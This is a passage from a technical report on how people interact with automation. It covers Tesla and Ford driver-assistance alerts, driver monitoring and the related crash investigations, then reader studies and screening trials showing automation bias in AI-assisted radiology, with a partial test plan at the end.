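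UN Regulation 157 allows drivers at least ten seconds to take over when they are permitted to stop watching the road. A driver using a Level 2 system is supposed to be watching already, so a manufacturer can easily assume a reaction time that only an attentive driver would achieve. If distraction raises the reaction time from three seconds to six, a warning timed for an attentive driver comes three seconds too late, and a car at 108 km/h travels 90 metres in that time.

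### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's most capable Level 2 system and relies only on cameras to monitor the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software that should warn the driver when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras.

At 30 m/s in fog that limits visibility to 100 metres, no warning about a stationary vehicle can come early enough for a driver who takes three seconds to respond. The car would have to slow to about 22 m/s (79 km/h) for 100 metres to be enough. The driver therefore needs a warning about the fog itself, before any obstacle comes into view.

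The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. It had identified nine, one of them fatal, by March 2026, when it closed the first stage of the investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD either did not detect that its vision had deteriorated or did not alert the driver in time to react.

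Tesla started work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. It told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. By Tesla's own estimate, the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" method that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

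The nine crashes do not show how often the warnings fail, because they leave out every drive on which an alert worked. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which can lead to a recall. The document that opened it, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related. It extends the concern to the updated detection system.

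### Separating the perception failure from the warning failure

In each of the additional crashes that Tesla's responses revealed, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Better cameras, additional sensors or a better model might fix this perception failure. The missing or late alert is a separate failure. A driver who learns early enough that the cameras are unreliable may avoid a vehicle that FSD never detects.

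If the software detected the glare long before impact but alerted the driver only a second before it, the late alert is clearly an interface hazard. A case in which the software never detected the glare is harder to classify. If the camera images clearly showed that the sun had washed out the road ahead, the information was available, and the missing alert is also an interface hazard. If the images looked normal and the model missed a vehicle, there was no degradation for the detector to report.

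The distinction affects what counts as a successful fix. An update that helps the model see through glare could prevent some crashes without making alerts earlier in dense fog, and a better detector could warn the driver in time without improving FSD's view of the road. Tesla's three-of-nine estimate would be more informative if it separated crashes in which FSD would have seen the vehicle from those in which the driver would have been alerted earlier.

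In one of the two Ford crashes, the car detected the hazard too late to give the driver time to react. It was travelling at 72 mph in Philadelphia when its sensors detected a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. The software requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, when the car was at most 6.5 metres away. NTSB investigators could not tell whether the driver received the warning, but even a louder one would have made no difference.

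### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for the parts of a time budget. For each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, Tesla must give the time:

- from when the obscured view begins to when the system recognises it;
- from recognition to the decision to continue or disengage;
- from first detection to any alert;
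- from the alert to disengagement.

Tesla must also describe how the car brakes or steers, if it does, before it disengages. An assessor could add these times to the driver's reaction and braking times and compare the total with the time available. For example, if recognition takes two seconds and the alert takes another second, a driver who takes three seconds to react at 30 m/s needs a total of 8.1 seconds, or 244 metres.

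In the letter, NHTSA also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, a driver who is looking at a phone gets no warning, though the change could be reasonable if the alert was often false. NHTSA asks for the reasons for the change and for any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. It also asks whether drivers can dismiss alerts and what trade-offs Tesla made to reduce false detections.

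Other questions concern what drivers expect before an alert. The letter lists 15 public statements, including a Tesla post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether each one is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believed these statements would have less reason to prepare to take over in fog, though the agency has not concluded that they misled anyone. It also requests Tesla's research on reaction times, including how the company recruited participants, which would show whether it tested typical drivers or its own staff.

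Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a reply, a recall or a decision to close the investigation.

### Which functions are active

Mode confusion can arise in a car even when every indicator is correct, as it can in an aircraft. Ford's BlueCruise, the Level 2 system in both Ford crashes, has two modes with different icons. Hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, and uses a camera to monitor where the driver is looking. Hands-required mode works on other roads too, and also checks for force on the steering wheel. If the driver accelerates above 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system automatically switches to hands-required mode.

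The other Ford crash happened in San Antonio. Data from about ten minutes of that trip show several changes between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice, BlueCruise switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel, and both times the car detected the driver's hands within two seconds. The message evidently worked for this driver, although his response showed only that he would hold the wheel. Several minutes later, he hit a stationary vehicle without braking.

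BlueCruise's behaviour can also change without a change of mode. It controls speed using Ford's adaptive cruise control, which above 65 mph does not slow down for stationary vehicles. Both Fords were travelling at over 70 mph. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but does not mention this limit. A driver who has seen the car stop behind stationary traffic at 60 mph could reasonably expect it to do the same at 70.

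Automatic emergency braking is separate from cruise control, but drivers can switch it off and continue to use BlueCruise. Ford told the NTSB that it does not expect current emergency braking systems to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence in conditions like those of the two crashes. Ford also defended the cruise-control limit, arguing that the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or bridge for a stationary vehicle at long range, and that sudden braking without cause endangers the traffic behind. It considers its approach consistent with the rest of the industry.

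This is a legitimate reason not to brake, but it makes the driver the main protection against a known hazard. The car could lower its maximum hands-free speed to 65 mph, or show a message when it passes that speed. Drivers might soon stop noticing a message that appeared on every highway trip, so the lower speed is the safer choice. The NTSB recommended that federal guidelines tie the maximum speed of such systems to their overall capabilities.

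Drivers can also turn off a function without meaning to. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In 111 of the 467 crashes the agency categorized, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer, the steering function. These crashes do not establish what each driver believed, but they show why a small movement of the wheel should not end automatic steering without alerting the driver.

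### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, according to the Associated Press report *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame* (Condon, 2026). He also told them he had passed out while using it, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home at 70 mph*.

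The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that the driver had engaged FSD. But data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

Tesla had already given a similar account. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver had overridden self-driving, reached 73 mph and kept the accelerator pressed after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The woman's family sued Tesla, claiming in part that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop (Transport Topics, 2026).

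The driver's statement that self-driving was on may be consistent with the data, because he had engaged FSD before his override changed what it controlled. The pedal data cannot show why he pressed the accelerator, what he thought the car would do, or whether he was conscious. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause and describes all aspects of the crash as still under investigation, although The Next Web wrote that it had found the driver, not FSD, responsible. NHTSA is conducting its own investigation, and the driver faces a manslaughter charge.

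To judge whether the interface contributed, investigators would need to know which functions remained active during the override and what the driver could see and hear. They would also need any record of his eyes and posture. If he was unconscious, a clearer display could not have helped, but a system that detected his condition might have. If he pressed the accelerator by mistake, the car could have treated full acceleration towards the end of a residential street as a probable error. If he pressed it deliberately, investigators would have to consider how far a driver-assistance system should limit a driver's commands.

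Drivers need to be able to override the car, for example when it hesitates in the middle of a junction. But a single "on" symbol is a poor way to show that the driver controls the speed while the car may still be steering. Separate indicators for steering, speed and braking would be clearer. A test team could have ordinary drivers press the accelerator while the system is active, then ask them which of the three the car is still handling and whether it would stop for an obstacle. Wrong answers would be direct evidence of mode confusion, which the Katy data do not provide.

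### Monitoring the driver

Warnings and indicators work only if the driver notices them. People are poor at watching automation that rarely fails, and several studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers look away for longer and do other things more often in Level 2 mode than when driving manually. Manufacturers therefore monitor the driver, but their systems measure only signs of attention, such as force on the wheel or gaze direction.

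NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, which is about how long a driver who takes three seconds to respond needs to avoid a crash at 30 m/s. The agency concluded that Autopilot's check on driver engagement was too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do.

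Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about 2 million US vehicles. A software update made the alerts more prominent and could suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update was enough, because crashes had continued in updated cars and owners could reverse part of the change. Anyone who cites the recall in a safety argument as proof of adequate monitoring should also give the outcome of the second investigation.

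The San Antonio crash shows how a camera can follow a driver's gaze correctly and still classify a distracted driver as attentive. BlueCruise gives an alert after five seconds of continuous looking away from the road. It restarts the count whenever it detects a forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked in this order:

| Direction | Duration |
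|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, probably for navigation. The system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. Under the same rule, a driver could look away from the road for 4.8 seconds, glance back for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, despite looking away 96% of the time.

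The driver had received alerts for longer glances 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The second was early enough, since at 74.7 mph it came about 267 metres before impact, and the three-second driver would need roughly 180 metres at that speed. But it was only a prompt to look at the road, and it did not keep his attention there. Another car blocked the lane ahead until it swerved moments before the crash, so he may have looked up before the stationary vehicle was visible. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that he had adequate opportunity to see and avoid it.

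Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, uses a stricter test. To earn its top ratings, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period, and restart the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a car that met this standard would have identified him as distracted. That might not have prevented the crash, since two earlier alerts had failed to change his behaviour. A system that also slowed the car after repeated distraction would depend less on the driver's response. BlueCruise can brake to a low speed or a stop, but only if the driver keeps ignoring the alerts without looking back at the road.

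In Philadelphia, the problem was the camera's position. The system recorded the driver as looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds before impact, but an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators reproduced her position in another Mach-E and had a person look directly at a phone held there. The system consistently classified the person as looking through the windshield, because the camera sits below the top of the wheel and cannot detect an object between the driver and the road.

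The phone was probably only one factor. The NTSB's probable cause also includes alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and the driver was travelling about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone. BlueCruise's camera system was not designed to detect impairment.

### Steering wheel or camera

The two kinds of monitoring miss different drivers. The alert times in the table are those of the Ford system.

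| | Steering-wheel sensor | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Force on the wheel | Direction of the eyes and head |
| Whom it can miss | A driver who holds the wheel while reading | A driver who looks at a phone in line with the road |
| How a driver might deceive it | By attaching a weight to the wheel | By glancing at the road just often enough |
| First alert | After 15 seconds without force | After 5 seconds of looking away |
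| Distance covered by then at 30 m/s | 450 metres | 150 metres |

A camera is a better single choice than a steering-wheel force sensor, because it measures where the driver is looking and can respond sooner. The NTSB earlier asked six manufacturers that relied only on wheel force to find a more effective method, and it considers one manufacturer's response unacceptable. Using both sensors is better still, and the NTSB calls Ford's combination an improvement over wheel force alone. But Ford combines them only in its hands-required mode, and both crashes happened in the hands-free mode. A wheel sensor might not have triggered a warning for the Philadelphia driver anyway, because her forearms were resting on the wheel.

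The NTSB adopted its findings on the Ford crashes on 31 March 2026. It recommended that Ford's new cars detect repeated short distractions, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also wants BlueCruise to require active emergency braking. According to Newsday (2026), Ford says BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. That describes the design accurately, but it doesn't address the finding that the monitoring rated a distracted driver as attentive.

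The NTSB cannot order Ford or NHTSA to act, but it has asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. This repeats its 2020 request for performance standards. NHTSA presented initial research results in November 2025 but has not issued such a standard. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026.

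Until a US standard exists, an assessor can ask a manufacturer to replay the San Antonio sequence of glances and repeat the Philadelphia phone test. The manufacturer should report how quickly drivers look up after an alert and how long they keep watching the road. If most look back at the screen within a few seconds, the safety analysis should assume a distracted driver's reaction time.

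## Testing readers and AI together in medical imaging

Radiologists can become less watchful when software also analyzes the images, much as drivers do when the car steers itself. The effect is easier to measure in imaging than in driving because radiologists can read the same images again with a different display. In these experiments, called reader studies, researchers measure joint performance, which is the accuracy of the reader and the model working together.

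### Three displays of the same AI results

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) changed only how the AI's results were presented. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. For each image, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

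The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists believed they were testing different AI programs, but a researcher had chosen all the results in advance. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and a researcher read it aloud. In two of these sessions, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in one that they would be deleted. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area on each image labeled abnormal.

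The AI was wrong about the same 12 images each time. It labeled four of the 45 cancers as normal and eight of the 45 cancer-free images as abnormal.

| Session | Cancers missed, of the four the AI called normal | Unneeded scans, of the eight the AI wrongly called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label kept on file, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

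The AI's sensitivity was 91% and its specificity 82% in all three sessions, so neither figure could have helped predict the differences between sessions. The radiologists' unaided accuracy was an even worse guide. A safety analyst who relied on it would have expected them to catch 97% of the cancers the AI missed, but they caught 67% when the AI's result was shown as a label alone and kept on file.

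The experiment gives good evidence that a wrong label misleads radiologists, but much weaker evidence about which display is best. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who had realized the cover story was false. That left five readers and four AI-missed cancers, or 20 readings per session, so each reading accounted for five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval was 21.5% to 46.9% for the bare label on file and 9.4% to 39.6% for the version with boxes. The difference between these two displays was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Deleting the label significantly reduced unneeded scans, but not missed cancers.

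The order of the sessions adds to the doubt, because the session without AI always came first and the one with boxes always came last. Practice should have helped the radiologists in later sessions. It cannot explain why they missed more cancers once the AI appeared, but it could explain why they did better with boxes. The AI drew no box on the four cancers it missed, so adding boxes did not change the "Normal" label the radiologists saw on those X-rays. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on other images and left more attention for those labelled normal. That is plausible, but the radiologists were also seeing those four X-rays for the fourth time.

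### Calculating joint misses

To find out how many cancers the reader and the AI miss together, an analyst splits the cancers by whether the AI found them:

P(joint miss) = P(AI misses) × P(reader misses | AI misses) + P(AI finds) × P(reader misses | AI finds)

The vertical bar means "given that". In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the AI missed 4 of 45 cancers, or 8.9%. The first half of the formula then gives:

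- bare label on file: 8.9% × 33.0% = 2.9% of all cancers;
- label on file, with boxes: 8.9% × 20.7% = 1.8%;
- the same cancers without AI: 8.9% × 2.7% = 0.2%.

These are only the misses among cancers that the AI labeled normal. The second half of the formula covers the other 41 cancers. Radiologists found more of those in every session with AI than without it, and more with boxes than with only the label on file.

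Whether the AI helps overall depends on how much it lowers the radiologists' miss rate on the cancers it finds. The bare label added misses equal to 2.7% of all cancers (2.9% minus 0.2%), so it would have to lower that rate by at least 3.0 percentage points to make up for them. With boxes, 1.8 points would be enough.

Multiplying an AI model's miss rate by a radiologist's, a common shortcut, gives their joint miss rate only if the radiologist finds AI-missed cancers as easily as any others, is not influenced by the absence of an AI flag, and never rejects a cancer the AI found. If the model misses 10% of cancers and the radiologist working alone misses 20%, multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 2%. But if the radiologist misses 60% of the cancers the AI misses, the joint rate is already 6%, before counting cancers that the AI found and the radiologist rejected.

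The same formula works for false alarms, with cancer-free images in place of cancers.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions on mammograms. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), 27 radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging, after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

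| Radiologists | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns cover different mammograms, and neither shows how the radiologists would have rated them without AI, so the difference of 60 percentage points for inexperienced radiologists does not measure a loss of that size. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column, while wrong ones lowered those in the second.

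To compare reasonable and wrong AI estimates on the same cases, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, wrote two versions of each of 15 breast cases, one with a reasonable AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. They showed each of 20 residents only one version of each case. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For cancers, their score fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did about as well with either estimate (90.7% and 89.3%). But the residents read descriptions instead of images, and the AI was wrong in about half the cases, so the results do not show how often trainees would make these mistakes at work.

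A study of residents using a real product had more favourable results. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents assessed 223 breasts, first alone and four weeks later with AI. They changed their category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Of the readings that experts considered suspicious enough for a biopsy category, residents agreed on 72.0% without AI and 82.3% with it. Some of this improvement may come from looking twice, since the AI always came second. The residents also saw their own first answers, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds. The reference standard was expert opinion, so the study did not measure how many cancers the residents found.

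Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested readers in a better order. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. In the first session they used a commercial AI program for half the scans and worked alone on the rest, and in the second session they swapped the halves. The program raised false alarms on ten of the scans.

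AI both helped and hindered the three least experienced radiologists the most. With AI they found every aneurysm, compared with 69% without it. But when the AI raised a false alarm, they rated the vessel as certainly normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI, and they recommended more follow-up MRI scans. The three most experienced radiologists gave that rating 19 times both with and without AI. Specificity across all nine readers was 79% with and without AI. In the least experienced group it fell from 81% to 66% with AI, although with so few readings that fall could be due to chance.

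Experience offers less protection when the AI fails to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten NHS breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, on 60 mammograms, using a commercial product and its real errors. For the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on those images when using AI. The readers did the unaided round first, so practice should have improved their results in the second.

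An experiment with older software found the same pattern. Bernstein and colleagues cite work by Alberdi and colleagues, who gave mammograms to two groups of readers. When computer-aided detection missed a cancer, 21% of the readers who used it said cancer was present, compared with 46% of those who worked without it.

False alarms had the opposite effect in the study by Taib and colleagues. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of ten readers would have recalled the woman without AI, but only two with it, even though the AI had marked three areas. The low suspicion scores on those marks (35%, 35% and 10%) may have reassured the readers.

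Another eye-tracking study, described by RSNA (2025), found that AI improved radiologists' accuracy on mammograms and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. The two studies are compatible, because if software draws attention towards the areas it marks, readers will find more cancers there and may find fewer elsewhere.

### Boxes or similar cases

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice. According to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI. Some saw a "local" explanation, a box around the abnormal area, while others saw a "global" one, similar images from earlier cases.

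| Explanation | Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local (box) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (similar images) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians' accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher with boxes than with similar images when the AI was right, and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong. Boxes therefore lead to more correct diagnoses whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time, which makes them the better choice if every mistake matters equally. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, physicians would diagnose about 86% of cases correctly with boxes and 79% with similar images.

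Some mistakes matter more than others, however, so a developer should choose boxes only after checking which diagnoses make up the extra errors. Physicians also accepted or rejected the AI's advice faster with boxes, whether or not the advice was right. The results are consistent with those of Bernstein and colleagues, because both experiments found that boxes help when the AI is right. They do not show whether boxes also make readers more careful with images without boxes.

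### Results from screening programmes

Large studies of breast screening have found clear benefits. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI marked suspicious areas and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and those with the highest risk scores to two. Sánchez reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings.

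The trial's final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. These include cancers that the AI and the radiologists missed together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

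The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, just inside the researchers' preset limit of 20% more. The trial is strong evidence against a large increase in joint misses, but it does not prove a reduction. It also tested a whole way of working, so it cannot show how much the marks on the images contributed.

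*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the "safety net" used in the German PRAIM study. A radiologist first reads the mammogram without any marks from the AI. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious but the AI rates it as highly suspicious, an alert appears and marks the area. The radiologist then either changes the assessment or rejects the alert.

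Among 260,739 women screened with AI, the numbers fell at each step:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the examination as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had called it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed the assessment | 1,077 |
| The woman returned for further tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were not simply following the software. A second radiologist read every mammogram, so some of the 204 cancers might have been found anyway. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women had to return for tests when AI was used.

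Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing the alert late limits automation bias. Their argument is convincing for suspicious findings, because the radiologist has already searched the image by then. But the same software also tags more than half of all mammograms as "normal" in the worklist before anyone reads them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert.

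Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal in the AI group, and 25 among 107,164 such examinations in the comparison group, or about 13 and 23 per 100,000. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, 16 more than they did. The tag may have made them less careful, but the numbers are small and unadjusted, and radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Even if the tag caused them to miss all 16, the safety net found far more cancers than that.

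Gains elsewhere have been smaller. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that, among 10,889 women in a Scottish programme, AI support led to the detection of 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by routine screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell.

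Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, since some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. In PRAIM, much of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

### When readers reject a correct result

Joint performance can also fall short because readers trust the model too little. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google model on 115,973 NHS mammograms. The model alone detected 54.1% of cancers, while the first human reader detected 43.7%. Both figures look low because the totals include cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later.

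Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested whether this advantage holds in use. For about 45,600 women, they replaced the second reader with the same model. When local rules called for arbitration, for example because the AI and the first reader disagreed, pairs drawn from 22 human readers made the final decision.

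| Sensitivity | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| One human reader and the AI | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's initial advantage of almost ten percentage points. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Arbitration did raise specificity in the AI group, as intended, from 88.2% to 96.8%.

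The arbitrators often had good reason to be sceptical. Of 84 overruled cases in which experts had marked where the cancer was, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36. In another 24, it had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. A better explanation might have persuaded the arbitrators in some of those 24 cases, but some early cancers may look like normal tissue to a human. The hospital could not have predicted from the model's accuracy how many of its correct results the arbitrators would accept.

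### Rare errors and average benefit

The reader studies and the screening studies measure different parts of the joint-miss formula, which is why they seem to conflict. An experiment with many AI errors mostly estimates how often readers err when the AI does. A screening study measures the total, in which AI errors count only as often as they occur in screening.

The same readers and software can do badly in one study and well in the other. For example, suppose AI lowers the readers' miss rate from 20% to 10% for cancers the AI finds (invented figures) and raises it from 29% to 61% for cancers the AI misses (medians from Taib and colleagues).

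| Share of cancers the AI misses | Missed by readers alone | Missed by readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| 24% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 35% | 23.2% | 27.9% |

In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%). A display that reduces joint misses by more than a quarter in ordinary use would therefore increase them in that test.

Hospitals still have reason to consider the experiments. A woman whose cancer the AI misses is worse off in every row of the table, even where the average improves. The share of cancers the AI misses can also rise after a hospital changes its X-ray equipment or its threshold, and the benefit would then shrink or disappear.

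The 61% also can't be assumed to hold in practice. Readers who see many AI errors in an experiment may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work, where months of correct results may lead them to check less. Sánchez concludes that such experiments show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but do not give a realistic estimate of the size of the effect. According to the review, trials usually have enough participants to detect a benefit but seldom enough to detect harm, so weak evidence of harm does not show that a system is safe.

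In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, breast radiologist Pesapane recalls that US hospitals adopted computer-aided detection on a large scale, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit. Pesapane blames both the software and the way people evaluated and used it.

### Pressure to agree with the AI

Radiologists may also follow the AI because disagreeing with it could look bad in court. Bernstein led a second study, this time with more than 1,300 members of the public as mock jurors. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes, they considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the case of a missed brain bleed, the share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

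- just over 56% when there was no mention of AI;
- half when the AI had also missed the bleed;
- nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order another scan whenever the AI reports a finding, even if the finding looks like a false alarm. Two of the nine radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to do so. The same pressure could explain why radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment ordered more unneeded scans when the AI's label stayed on file. That experiment probably understated the effect, because nobody could sue the participants.

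Giving jurors the AI's error rate is a better remedy than deleting the AI's results, which would relieve the pressure but destroy the evidence a hospital needs to investigate mistakes. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Pesapane recommends that radiologists write one line explaining their reasons whenever they overrule the AI. These notes would also show the hospital where the software tends to fail.

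### A test plan

A test team needs enough AI errors to measure how readers respond to them. Bernstein and colleagues had 20 readings of AI-missed cancers per display. To estimate a miss rate of about 20% to within five percentage points, a team would need around 250 independent readings. Twenty readers each reading 15 AI-missed cancers would give 300, but readings of the same image are not fully independent, so adding cancers would help more than adding readers. The errors should come from the model's own past mistakes, because invented ones may be much easier or harder to notice.

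At realistic cancer prevalence, a reader rarely sees a case where the AI has missed a cancer. In the studies of real screening populations in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of examinations had cancer. If 0.6% of women have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, a reader would see one AI-missed cancer in about 1,700 mammograms. A test set in which half the images show cancer would include more of these misses, but it can also bias readers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a higher proportion of cancers may subconsciously change how readily a radiologist calls an image abnormal.

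A workable compromise is to mix 15 cancers that the AI missed and 15 that it found into about 1,500 ordinary archive images, which readers review over several weeks. Cancer would then appear in 2% of the images. Because the AI would still miss half of the cancers in the test, the team should measure the reader's miss rate separately for each group rather than use the overall rate. It should then put the hospital's real share of AI-missed cancers into the joint-miss formula.

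Readers should use the actual screen, with the threshold, labels, marks and earlier images they would have at work. They should also know whether the hospital will keep the AI's results. Some images should have no AI result, to test whether readers notice that it is missing. In the Scottish programme, a software fault kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI, and the AI's rules excluded another 1,260.

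The order of conditions should differ between readers. Kim and colleagues achieved this with two halves of a case set. A team with three displays and an unaided condition can divide the images into four sets and rotate them:

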